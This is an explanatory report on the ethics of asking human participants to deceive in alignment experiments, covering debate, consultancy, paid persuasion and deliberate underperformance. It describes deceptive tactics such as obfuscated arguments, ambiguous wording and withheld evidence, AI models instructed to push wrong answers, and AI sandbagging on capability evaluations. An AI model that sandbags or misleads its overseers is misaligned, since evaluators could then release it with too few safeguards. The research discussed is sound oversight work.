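# Asking Human Participants to Deceive in Alignment Experiments: Research Ethics and Practice

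## Why alignment researchers ask people to deceive

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what people want. Most alignment experiments use only software, but some put human participants in the role of an AI system. Researchers ask these participants to behave as a badly aligned system might, for instance by arguing for an answer they know is wrong or deliberately scoring lower on a test than they could. Other participants are the targets of this deception and have to work out what to believe.

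Alignment researchers ask people to deceive because they can't test a method for supervising untrustworthy AI unless something in the test is untrustworthy. For years, the available AI systems lied too clumsily to fill that role. Researchers learn very little about how a judge would do against a skilled liar by watching that judge catch a clumsy one, so they turned to people, who were the most skilled liars available.

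### The methods under test

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate or compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This method is only as good as the ratings. Someone who cannot tell whether a computer program works will reward programs that look as if they work, and the system will learn to write those, whether or not it intends to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

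Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback when its work is too hard for people to check efficiently. In 2018, Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as one solution. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, a less informed judge decides between them, and the winner gets the reward. Proponents hope that lying is a losing strategy, because the liar has to keep a false story consistent against an opponent who knows just as much. If judges believe well-made falsehoods, the same training will produce systems that are very good at lying.

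To test whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, though the judge can usually ask questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, in which the rater hears only from the system under review. Both protocols require someone to lie, because one of the two debaters always defends the false answer and the consultant defends it in half of sessions on average.

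Researchers can test whether a judge catches honest mistakes without asking anyone to lie, but they need a deceiver to test whether the judge catches deliberate falsehoods. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is. In their version, one AI model proposes its own solution to a coding or logic problem, another model, the critic, says whether it agrees, and neither has to argue against its own view. Judges labelled solutions more accurately with the critic than without it in three of five pairings of models. But the wrong answers in such a test are honest mistakes, and a judge who catches those may still miss a falsehood designed to get past them.

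Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, raises the same difficulty. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that debate training could cap the share of a system's outputs that are misaligned, provided the system does not sandbag during training. They say they do not know how to guarantee this. Researchers who want to practise detecting sandbagging need test-takers who are doing it, and people can do it when asked.

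### People in the place of machines

In 2019, Irving and Askell wrote that debate in ordinary language was "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems". They proposed that researchers run the whole game with people, using two human debaters and a human judge, to find out whether human judgment is good enough before AI systems can debate. Researchers in human-computer interaction already used a similar technique, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person operates what the user takes for a machine. But in Irving and Askell's design, the judge knows that the debaters are people and that the task is to find out which of them is telling the truth.

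They had already tried this on a small scale. In one game, the debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only the rectangles they draw on it and a single pixel that each may reveal at the end. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller patches until one pixel settled it. But Irving and Askell distrusted the result, because a judge could ruin the game by giving each side 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. A human liar would stall where a truthful person would not, but an AI liar might not stall either. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

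Irving and Askell were more worried that people might lie badly, from lack of practice or because they dislike doing it. Honest debaters would then win and the protocol would look sound, but a capable AI would later defeat it. The experiments therefore need good liars, so Irving and Askell suggested training debaters, letting them practise against one another and keeping the ones who win. A New York University team later ran human debates on a larger scale, and other groups have paid people to mislead strangers in quizzes.

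The best argument that researchers can learn from human deceivers comes from human debates that OpenAI ran around 2020. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous wording or what became known as obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning containing a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Theorists have since designed new protocols to block these tactics. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives both failures as examples of what trials with people can reveal. The institute wants researchers to test oversight protocols empirically, with human participants wherever AI models are not yet capable enough to carry out the protocols.

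One trial the institute has in mind is prover-estimator debate, in which a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns each a probability. The institute lists it as untested and asks for a version with people. Another is a repeat of cross-examination, a remedy for the ambiguous-wording trick. Human stand-ins fit this method poorly because it relies on snapshots of a debater's mental state. An operator can save a copy of a software debater and question it later, but can't do that with a person.

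The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The fund put £27 million into its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applications have since closed, and the institute says on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The call is therefore best read as a list of experiments that somebody ought to run, rather than as an offer of funding.

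### What persuasive models have changed

Researchers originally used people because machines could not argue well enough, but that reason no longer holds. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to steer quiz takers towards assigned answers and gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model that is now old. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with the model and 35% of the time with a human persuader.

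Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people's agreement with policy positions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. No one had to argue for a claim they knew was false, so the result concerns persuasion in general. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Debate protocols often cap the length of each turn (Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words), so a practised human deceiver may be a closer match for a model in that setting than the 4.6-point gap suggests.

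Even so, researchers who want to run an ordinary debate no longer need human debaters. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for every speaking role and people only as judges. They collected 507 judgments across their human experiments. Individual judges' accuracy rose from 41% before reading a debate to 58% afterwards, while consultancy produced no gain. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also used AI debaters, who argued about COVID-19 while people with mainstream or sceptical views judged who was right. Models still have one weakness as liars, which is that their developers train them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues feared that two such debaters would drift towards the same position in different words, so they instructed each side to keep to one line of reasoning.

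Human deceivers still have a narrower role as a baseline, because a claim that AI misleads people unusually well is hard to interpret without knowing how well humans do it. Liu and colleagues needed paid human persuaders for this comparison. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did too in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

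The other use of human participants is to test new protocols, which researchers keep proposing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contains another, with a proof that nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the structure of human judgments. Such protocols probably don't need people as debaters, since the institute's own condition for using them, that models are not yet capable enough, applies to fewer cases with each generation of models. They do still need people as judges, the targets of the deception, and better AI can't replace them because the open question is how people judge.

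### Who misleads whom

These experiments involve three parties. The researcher designs the study. An instructed deceiver is a participant whom the researcher openly asks to make someone else believe something false. The target is whoever an instructed deceiver or an AI system tries to mislead, typically a judge, a quiz taker or an annotator (someone paid to rate or label AI outputs). "Deception in research" can refer to any of three relations among these parties, and discussions often shift from one to another.

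Sometimes the study design is deceptive, meaning that the researcher misleads the participant. Jones and colleagues told students that they would discuss reasoning questions with "an advisor". The researchers did not say that the advisor was an AI model or that they had assigned it an answer to argue for, but they did warn that it might not always be correct.

In other studies, one participant misleads another. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, human persuaders saw a tag beside each question showing whether to push the right or wrong answer, and they earned money when the quiz taker complied. Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, so a successful lie reduced their earnings. The researchers had told quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The persuaders knowingly made false statements, but the researchers gave no false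 account of the set-up.

An AI system can also mislead the participant, as Claude did in the other arm of that experiment, with the same tags and the same aim. The AI system then composes the falsehood on a human's orders. These relations can also combine. In the study by Jones and colleagues, an AI system argued for false answers, and the researchers concealed this from the students. The researchers told the model that it could give false information and that the participant had consented to temporary deception.

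### The vocabulary of research ethics

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in a study after the researcher has explained what it involves, what the risks are, and that they may stop. Deception makes this difficult because nobody can agree to a detail the researcher is hiding. Jones and colleagues took a middle course by warning participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and promising a full explanation afterwards.

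In the debriefing, researchers explain what they did and why, and correct any false beliefs the study gave participants. The students received a list of every question they had answered, with the right answers, and learned that the advisor was an AI following instructions.

Before researchers can ask people to deceive in an experiment, an ethics committee normally has to approve the plan. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), and it applies federal rules on research with people.

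Those rules rest on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and to protect those who are less able to. This principle clearly applies to a target who does not know what is going on. It also applies to an instructed deceiver, who knows everything, but there the question is whether they could comfortably have refused. Beneficence requires researchers to keep harm low and ensure that the likely benefits justify any harm that remains. In this field the benefit is mostly knowledge about how to supervise future AI systems, which is hard to weigh against a lost quiz bonus or an unpleasant half hour.

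Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. If these studies lead to safer AI, nearly everyone benefits. But the participants who have lied or been lied to are mostly crowd workers on platforms such as Prolific, where Liu and colleagues recruited, and undergraduates in psychology departments.

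## What human debaters and paid persuaders have been asked to do

Researchers have asked people to argue for wrong answers in two kinds of experiment. In debates, a small group of experienced debaters argues for wrong answers repeatedly, usually against an opponent who defends the right one. In persuasion experiments, hundreds of strangers each spend about half an hour trying to mislead someone over text chat, with nobody to contradict them. Where researchers measured success, most attempts to mislead failed. But the success rates are easy to misread, and the published accounts describe the targets more fully than the people who tried to mislead them.

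### Contractors, students and strangers

OpenAI ran human debates in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe pairs of debaters, some of them hired contractors, arguing over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team looked for questions that debaters could reliably answer and that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. The debater with the right answer had to be honest throughout, and the judge knew that exactly one of the two was trying to make true claims.

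The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They first planned to show transcripts to online crowd workers, but worried that these workers rushed. They switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. So the team stopped comparing accuracy rates and worked mostly in-house. They ran debates, identified whatever had let the dishonest side win, wrote a rule to block it, and ran more debates. The dishonest debater's job is close to a security tester's, because the employer wants the attack to succeed so that it exposes the weakness.

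New York University's debates were a more conventional experiment, with a fixed procedure and a comparison condition. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, all employed by the university during the study. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience studying Jewish legal reasoning.

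Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Because the stories were fictional, judges could almost never guess the answer from what they already knew. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software highlighted as verbatim. After each round, the judge could ask questions. The judge also stated how likely each answer seemed and decided whether to continue. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters.

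All 19 participants signed up both to argue and to judge, so someone who misled a judge in one session could be the judge in the next. The team collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies between February and August 2023. Participants therefore defended the answer marked wrong roughly 200 times, or about ten times each on average.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues had already tested debates on questions from the same collection in 2022, and found that the debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. According to Michael and colleagues, debaters in those experiments wrote only one or two turns each, and judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. A debater who made a false claim faced at most one rebuttal. In the later design, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect to defend the lie. Michael and colleagues suspect that this led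 to fewer false claims and more useful arguments.

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, 354 people from Prolific served as persuaders. Each chatted with one quiz taker about ten questions with two possible answers. The answer they had to push was chosen at random, so on average each persuader had to push the wrong answer about five times in a session of around half an hour. They had up to three minutes per question and had to write at least two messages.

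The 123 human persuaders in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues also came from Prolific. They answered a set of reasoning questions themselves and then discussed five such questions with a partner, the target, arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Depending on the condition, that answer was wrong in about a tenth or about half of conversations. If no human persuader was available within three minutes, the researchers had to give the target an AI persuader instead, which happened for 66 of the 141 people in the AI condition.

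Some recent studies have paid people to persuade without assigning them a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), persuaders earned a bonus when a target chose the policy the persuader preferred, and targets earned one when they chose the policy that was best under values the researchers had given them. The payment scheme gave persuaders a motive to mislead but did not require them to lie. Participants were supposed to complete five conversations but averaged 2.7, because dropouts and matching problems disrupted the live pairing.

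Hackenburg and colleagues let their elite debaters vote on which policy positions to argue for, so they could pick the ones they expected to argue best. The debaters then spent about eight paid hours preparing.

### Wrong answers and insincere arguments

Participants told to argue for the wrong answer are not always lying. A lie, in the ordinary sense, is something the speaker believes to be false, and participants sometimes disagree with the answer key.

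After the New York debates, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the whole story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it a toss-up 10% of the time and thought it more likely wrong than right another 3% of the time. So in about one case in eight, the person on the "dishonest" side may have had a respectable argument.

The gap is wider in the quiz experiment. About a third of the questions Liu and colleagues used were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Nobody knew the answers, so the researchers gave persuaders the recent trend and treated an argument against the trend as deceptive. Someone who argues that a rising share price will fall is guessing and may be right, so the forecasts don't belong in a count of the study's instructed falsehoods.

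Jones and colleagues examined the effects of sincerity and truth separately. Persuaders answered the questions before arguing about them, so the researchers knew when someone was arguing against their own view, which happened in 48% of conversations. In each pair's last conversation, sincerity made no overall difference, with persuaders winning 50% of the time when they argued for their original answer and 48% when they argued against it. But when persuaders argued for a false answer, those who had rejected it succeeded only 26% of the time, while those who believed it succeeded 43% of the time. Persuaders succeeded most often, 74% of the time, when they had first got a question wrong and then had to argue for the right answer.

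So people persuaded others of their honest mistakes more often than of deliberate falsehoods. This fits Irving and Askell's worry that human debaters would lie badly, but the evidence is weak. The analysis was exploratory, and in these last conversations the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The questions may also explain part of the difference, because if the persuader could tell an answer was false, the partner probably could too.

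### How people misled their judges

At OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often argued for the wrong answer without saying anything that was false by itself. The debater would break the problem down in the wrong way, then make true claims that led to the wrong answer within that framework. If the judge accepted the framework, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking it and had little room left to explain the physics.

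Dishonest debaters also dodged questions. In one exchange, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice froze unevenly. The opponent stalled by pretending not to understand, then replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered.

When the team changed the rules to make debaters address one specific claim at a time, dishonest debaters began using ambiguous terms. Suppose a debater says that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice together with the air, in which case the displacement does not change. It can also mean only the remaining ice, whose displacement increases without pushing any water out of the tub. The debater uses the second meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the first to defend the claim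 about spilling. The honest debater could explain this kind of switch, but seldom clearly enough for the judge to follow within a tight character limit.

The remedy, cross-examination, requires saved copies of a debater, which people can't provide, so OpenAI had to improvise a substitute. In one version, a debater who thought the opponent's answer had shifted to suit the argument could return the debate to an earlier point. The opponent then had to commit to an answer before the two replayed the debate from there. This worked only if both sides acted in good faith, so the dishonest debater had to mislead the judge while being open with the opponent. A researcher would need to explain this unusual role carefully.

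In New York, participants misled judges mostly by leaving things out. Michael and colleagues reviewed the consultancies in which the judge chose wrongly and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In one example, the question was why a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War" sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats.

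The dishonest debater said that the spy wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the United States, and supported this with genuine quotations from the scene of the sale and a few remarks about the real Cold War. The honest debater replied with later passages in which the spy plants evidence against the Cubans, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, with no opponent to quote those passages, the judge did not become that confident in the right answer.

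The team coached people to do this better in regular feedback sessions on debates and consultancies that had gone wrong. Dishonest consultants learned that when a judge asked for evidence on the other side, they could say the story contained none, or they could make a show of cooperating, which was useful once the judge had become suspicious. The team also coached judges and warned them not to trust consultants just for engaging with their questions. In debates, the dishonest debater often took longer to write. To keep judges from noticing this, the software hid both debaters' latest speeches until both had submitted.

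Debaters on the honest side did not always tell the truth. At least one lied on purpose, believing it would help, and in 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had said something false and the judge had found out. OpenAI's rules forbade this. A study that needs a truthful side should probably also say so in its instructions, because people who are trying to win will otherwise decide for themselves whether to lie.

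The human persuaders in the study by Liu and colleagues were paid strangers, and their methods were cruder. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, and some made things up. One had to talk a quiz taker out of the correct belief that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*. The persuader claimed to have read Darwin's letters and said that the ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and the quiz taker replied "Ok".

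Part of the contrast comes from the rules. A judge who can see verified quotations will catch a crude invention, so a debater does better by quoting selectively. Liu and colleagues banned web searches and gave each pair three minutes, so quiz takers had little but their own memory to check claims against. The protocol researchers choose therefore partly determines what kind of dishonesty they are asking for.

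### How often it worked

Dishonest consultants in New York deceived judges 40% of the time, compared with 35% for the human persuaders in the quiz experiment and 33% for those arguing for a false answer in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. These rates have different baselines, although they look similar.

The judges in New York began with no idea of the answer, so guessing would have made them right half the time. They did slightly better than that when they heard only from someone trying to mislead them, and much better when the deceiver had an opponent. They were right in 84% of human debates, so the dishonest debater won only about one in six. In consultancies, where a judge heard from just one person, they were right 74% of the time, counting honest and dishonest consultants together. The best two judges got all 36 of their debates right.

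The gap between 84% and 74% was barely statistically significant. The consultancies also came later in the project, with a somewhat different mix of people, though the gap remained narrowly significant after correcting for who was judging. Michael and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily, in which case debate is less safe than the 84% suggests.

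The same experiment included GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer. The students and researchers were far better at deceiving judges than GPT-4 was. Two years later, Liu and colleagues found the reverse with a newer model and untrained human persuaders.

Many people in the quiz experiment would have been wrong without being deceived. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right, and those whose human persuader was pushing the wrong answer got 62.4%. The deception lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, much less than a reader might infer from the 35% compliance rate. On questions with a known answer, which exclude the forecasts, only 28% complied.

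Truthful human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0%. Because the tags split the questions about evenly between truth and falsehood, the gains and losses cancel, and quiz takers with a human persuader were about as accurate overall as those with no persuader. If a study has the same persuader help on half the questions and mislead on the other half, targets as a group need not end up worse off, although unlucky individuals still will.

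Liu and colleagues found that human persuaders were as effective on the quiz's tenth question as on its first. Some quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while a human pushed the wrong one. They presumably noticed that their partner was unreliable, but they still followed that partner's advice almost as often as before, 59% of the time compared with 60%. With AI persuaders, the same experience made quiz takers noticeably more sceptical.

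The 33% in the study by Jones and colleagues is the most striking of the three figures. In the last conversation, the persuader always argued for the side opposite to the target's original answer, so every success with a false claim meant that someone gave up a right answer. Targets had been about 90% confident in their answers on average. The researchers showed them the correct answer immediately afterwards rather than at the end of the study. Human persuaders who argued for the truth persuaded 65% of their partners.

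### What researchers report about protecting participants

The quiz experiment has the fullest account of its safeguards. Liu and colleagues had approval from the ethics committee at one lead author's institution. They told participants the study's purpose, procedures and risks before asking for consent. Afterwards they told everyone whether the persuader had been a person or an AI, where that applied, and gave the right answers to all questions except the forecasts.

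The researchers also published the full instructions they gave the AI persuader, Claude, including an order never to reveal which answer it was pushing. They did not publish the instructions they gave the 354 human persuaders, so readers have to infer what those people were asked to do.

Jones and colleagues had IRB approval for all their experiments. The fourth used the consent and debriefing procedure from the first, with some listed changes, but they had written that debriefing for students whose advisor was an AI. In describing the fourth experiment, they do not explain what the human persuaders learned at the end, or whether anyone discussed with them what they had been doing. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* debriefed participants on whether their partner had been human.

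Neither the OpenAI team nor the New York team mentions an ethics review or a consent form in describing its methods. Both thank some of their debaters by name, which is normal with colleagues but very unusual with research subjects, so they may have thought of these people as staff. The New York study included some aftercare. After each session, everyone saw the correct answer and filled in a feedback form, and only then could participants see who the others had been. The group sessions also gave people a regular chance to talk about what had gone wrong, though the recorded advice includes "Hide your frustration."

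The feedback form had 19 items on topics such as the quality of the evidence, the clarity of the arguments and the judge's reasoning. None covered how debaters felt about arguing for something false. Liu and colleagues do not report asking their persuaders about this either. A few extra questions at the end of either study would have taken almost no time and would have provided the missing evidence.

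The table compares the studies in which researchers assigned people wrong answers to defend. "Not reported" means the researchers do not mention a safeguard in describing their methods, though they may have used it.

| Study | People who argued | Topic | How often the assigned answer was wrong | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | OpenAI's debaters, including contractors | Physics puzzles | For one of the two debaters in every debate | Ethics review, consent and debriefing not reported; judges knew that one debater was dishonest |
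| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, 12 of them student debaters | Science fiction stories | For one of the two debaters in every debate; in half of consultancies | Ethics review and consent not reported; correct answer and feedback form after each session, plus group feedback sessions |
| Liu and colleagues | 354 paid persuaders from Prolific | Trivia, questions with one made-up option, and forecasts | On about half of questions | Ethics committee approval, informed consent, debriefing of all participants |
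| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment | 123 paid persuaders from Prolific | Reasoning questions | In about 10% or 50% of conversations, depending on the condition | IRB approval, consent form that warned of deception, debriefing; no separate debriefing for persuaders reported |

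## People asked to underperform on purpose

People who sandbag mislead by getting things wrong on purpose, whereas debaters and persuaders mislead by what they write. A sandbagger often has no conversation partner, only a test and perhaps an examiner who later has to interpret the score.

AI developers test whether a model can do dangerous things and choose safeguards partly based on the results, so a model that hid an ability might be released with too few safeguards. Ordinary test results don't show who held back, because underperformance can only be judged against a test-taker's true ability, which *Propensities Please* (2026) points out may be unknown. If researchers choose who will underperform, they can check whether an examiner's judgments are right. People who underperform on purpose would also give researchers a baseline to compare models against, as human persuaders did in the quiz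 experiment.

No published alignment experiment appears to have asked people to sandbag. Researchers have mostly studied models trained to underperform, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), or told to underperform, as in *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026).

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that a model that underperforms when told to may only have shown that it follows instructions. The same objection applies to human volunteers. They can show how hard deliberate failure is to detect, but not how often anyone would fail on purpose without being asked.

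### Feigned injuries and false baselines

Neuropsychologists, who study how injury and illness affect thinking, have worked on this problem for decades. Someone seeking compensation may exaggerate a memory problem, and clinicians call this malingering. Real malingerers seldom admit it, so researchers run simulation studies. They ask some healthy volunteers to fake impairment and others to try their best, then check whether a test can distinguish the two groups.

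The neatest of these tests compares a person's score with what guessing would produce. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 40 two-option questions will guess about 20 correctly, and will get 13 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score far below chance suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. But even human malingerers rarely score below chance, as Cacioli notes, so clinicians combine several tests.

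Sports medicine offers the closest parallel to AI sandbagging. Before a season, many athletes take ImPACT, a computerised test of memory, attention and reaction time. They take it again after a blow to the head, and a drop from the preseason baseline suggests concussion. An athlete with a falsely low baseline may show no drop and return to play while injured. The American football quarterback Peyton Manning told an interviewer that he had deliberately done badly on baseline tests. ImPACT's built-in validity indicators flag results that look like poor effort, and researchers have tested these indicators by asking volunteers to do badly on purpose.

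The psychologist Kristi Erdal ran the first such study with 75 athletes at her college. Eight, or 11%, lowered their scores without triggering the indicators, according to Colorado College (2012). Erdal recruited only athletes who had finished playing for the college and did not plan to turn professional because, she said, "We didn't want to give them the ability to cheat."

Later studies added a group who did their best. Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, randomly assigned 40 people to sandbag and 37 to try their best. The indicators flagged 20 of the sandbaggers and nobody in the other group.

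These results may be closer than they look. Athletes in Erdal's study succeeded if they scored below their own earlier baseline without setting off an indicator, according to *Kristi Erdal publishes concussion study* (2012) in the student newspaper, The Catalyst. The remaining 89% could therefore include people who never managed to lower their scores. Yet the test's manual cites research that the test flags 89% of sandbaggers, according to *Outsmarting the test concussions impact*, a news story from Butler University, where Raab and Peak worked. *The effects of serial assessment using the trail making test in elite rugby league players* also still cites 10.7% as the share of college athletes who can fake undetected.

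*Immediate Post-Concussion and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)*, a review by Gaudet and Weyandt (2017), gives a fairer summary. Across four studies, the indicators detected about 80% of people who underperformed when told to. The review predates the 50% result, so the true figure may be lower.

### Coaching, motive and unease

A researcher who wants a hard test for examiners will be tempted to coach the sandbaggers. Coaching is the step that most needs justification, because people can use the skill of faking a poor result to commit fraud, whether to keep playing with an injury or to claim insurance money for one they don't have.

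The evidence that coaching helps people underperform undetected is mixed. Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult than It Appears*, compared people who did their best with uncoached and coached sandbaggers. ImPACT automatically flagged 60% of the uncoached group and 75% of the coached group, so coaching, if anything, made people easier to detect. A separate malingering test caught 80% of the uncoached group and 90% of the coached group. Adding extra indicators from within ImPACT identified 95% of the uncoached group and everyone in the coached group. Schatz and Glatts also note that coached participants had beaten other neuropsychological tests, and better coaching might have worked here too. Still, a researcher can't assume that coaching will make sandbaggers harder to detect.

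Researchers can get difficult cases without teaching anyone how to underperform. They can let volunteers fail in their own way, then build later detection exercises from the answer sheets that examiners misjudged.

Materia's (2022) master's thesis, *Does Cognitive Control Affect Successful "Sandbagging" of Concussion Symptoms?*, gives the fullest account of how to brief sandbaggers. Forty-four students took a different concussion test, which includes a walking task. Half of them read a story about a high-school footballer who hopes for a scholarship and decides to score just badly enough to stay on the field. In the story, Materia warned them that the test had effort indicators, but did not explain the indicators or describe how concussed people behave. Participants then restated the instructions in their own words. The sandbaggers reported more symptoms and did worse on an attention task,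 but mostly failed to change their walk convincingly.

Materia proposes that future studies coach people, for example by showing them how to mimic a concussion. That would answer a real question, but it would also give students the coaching that this study sensibly withheld. One parent interviewed for *Navigating uncertainty*, a study of what parents know about baseline testing, similarly feared that simply explaining how the process works would lead young athletes to game it.

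The students earned a $5 gift card and course credit, with no reported bonus for fooling the test. This avoids paying people to get better at faking, but an invented scholarship is a weaker incentive than a real one. Athletes with a place on the team at stake may try harder and practise, so detection rates from simulation studies could be too high. A prize for escaping detection would make the students' incentives more like the athletes', but it would also reward skill at faking.

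Materia also asked the sandbaggers what they were thinking, which the debate and quiz studies apparently did not do. Participants reported feeling uneasy. One disliked not trying their best, and another had trouble "getting into the mindset of someone trying to lie". So some people mind underperforming on purpose even when they are deceiving only a phone app. The thesis doesn't include how many felt that way or how strongly, and its questions were mainly about strategy.

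### Who gets hurt when the target is a test

Faking a low score can harm the people who rely on it, and the first of them may be the volunteer, though it cannot wrong the software that gives the test. If a faked score from a study is later used as an athlete's actual baseline, a doctor may miss a concussion. Erdal removed most of that risk by recruiting only athletes who had no next season. Materia neither required nor barred current athletes, and three of the 44 participants reported playing college club sports.

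Alignment researchers could cause a milder version of the same harm. A crowd worker who fails on purpose might lose a qualification or have work rejected if the platform's quality checks can't distinguish deliberate failure from carelessness. Asking a job applicant to fail a real skills test would be worse. Other researchers who compare AI systems with human scores could also underestimate people if they reused the data without knowing the failures were deliberate.

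Software flagged the suspect results in most of these concussion studies, so it is easy to forget about examiners. When a person interprets the results, test-takers who fake are deceiving that person. If nobody has told the examiner that some test-takers are faking, the researcher is deceiving the examiner too. The examiner may spend hours explaining a weakness that doesn't exist, then read about the mistake in a paper.

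The AI version of this exercise shows how to avoid the deception. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models and asked which were sandbagging. The team knew the rules of the game but not which models were which. In the first phase, it classified only one of the five correctly and mistook all three normal models for sandbaggers. In the second, it classified two correctly. Competent people can do badly at this, so researchers should tell examiners beforehand what they will publish about the examiners' performance.

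Honest test-takers can also be harmed by being wrongly flagged as faking. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders on ImPACT Validity Scores in High School Athletes* examined 33,772 athletes. The standard indicators marked 7.1% of all baselines invalid, but among athletes with a neurodevelopmental diagnosis or a history of special education, the rate ranged from 9.7% to 54.3%, depending on the criteria. An examiner could easily have mistaken some of Materia's students for fakers too. Before anyone had asked them to fail, five of the 22 future sandbaggers got most or all of the harder trials wrong on a simple task about arrows, perhaps because they had misunderstood it.

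Publication extends the risk to people who never joined the study. According to *Report concussion test susceptible to cheating* in Athletic Business, people have taken ImPACT more than 12 million times. Butler University's story about the 50% result plainly described what the undetected volunteers had done. A test developer's paper, *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion*, describes a hidden check for deliberate failure and prints a screenshot of it, so test takers who have seen the paper could recognize the check.

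But keeping quiet about the tests' failures would also hurt people. In *Sports Concussions and Sandbagging*, a 2013 essay for the Hastings Center, the bioethicists L. Syd M Johnson and Brad Partridge argue that athletes and parents who overestimate the protection these tests give can't make an informed choice about the risks of playing. Raab and colleagues also found an alternative cut-off that would have caught more of their sandbaggers than all the existing indicators together, and the test's makers can use it only if they hear about it. It is sensible to publish how often detection fails and to give the details of how it fails to the people who maintain the test. Alignment researchers have an extra reason to do this, because developers train models on public text, and a published guide to convincing failure could end up in the training data.

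### Sixty volunteers and three examiners

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether examiners can spot people who hold back on a test of programming knowledge. The researcher recruits 60 volunteers and writes two equally difficult versions of the test, to be used only in this study. Everyone takes the first version and tries their best. A computer then picks 30 volunteers at random, and the researcher asks them to score clearly lower on the second version without making it obvious. The other 30 try their best again.

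All 60 participants agree to take either role before the draw assigns them one. They may stop taking part afterwards but may not swap roles, because the two groups would no longer be comparable if people who hate failing on purpose could switch. Everyone gets the same fee and no coaching. The researcher doesn't screen out people with ADHD or dyslexia, because examiners will meet them in real life and leaving them out would make false accusations look rarer than they are.

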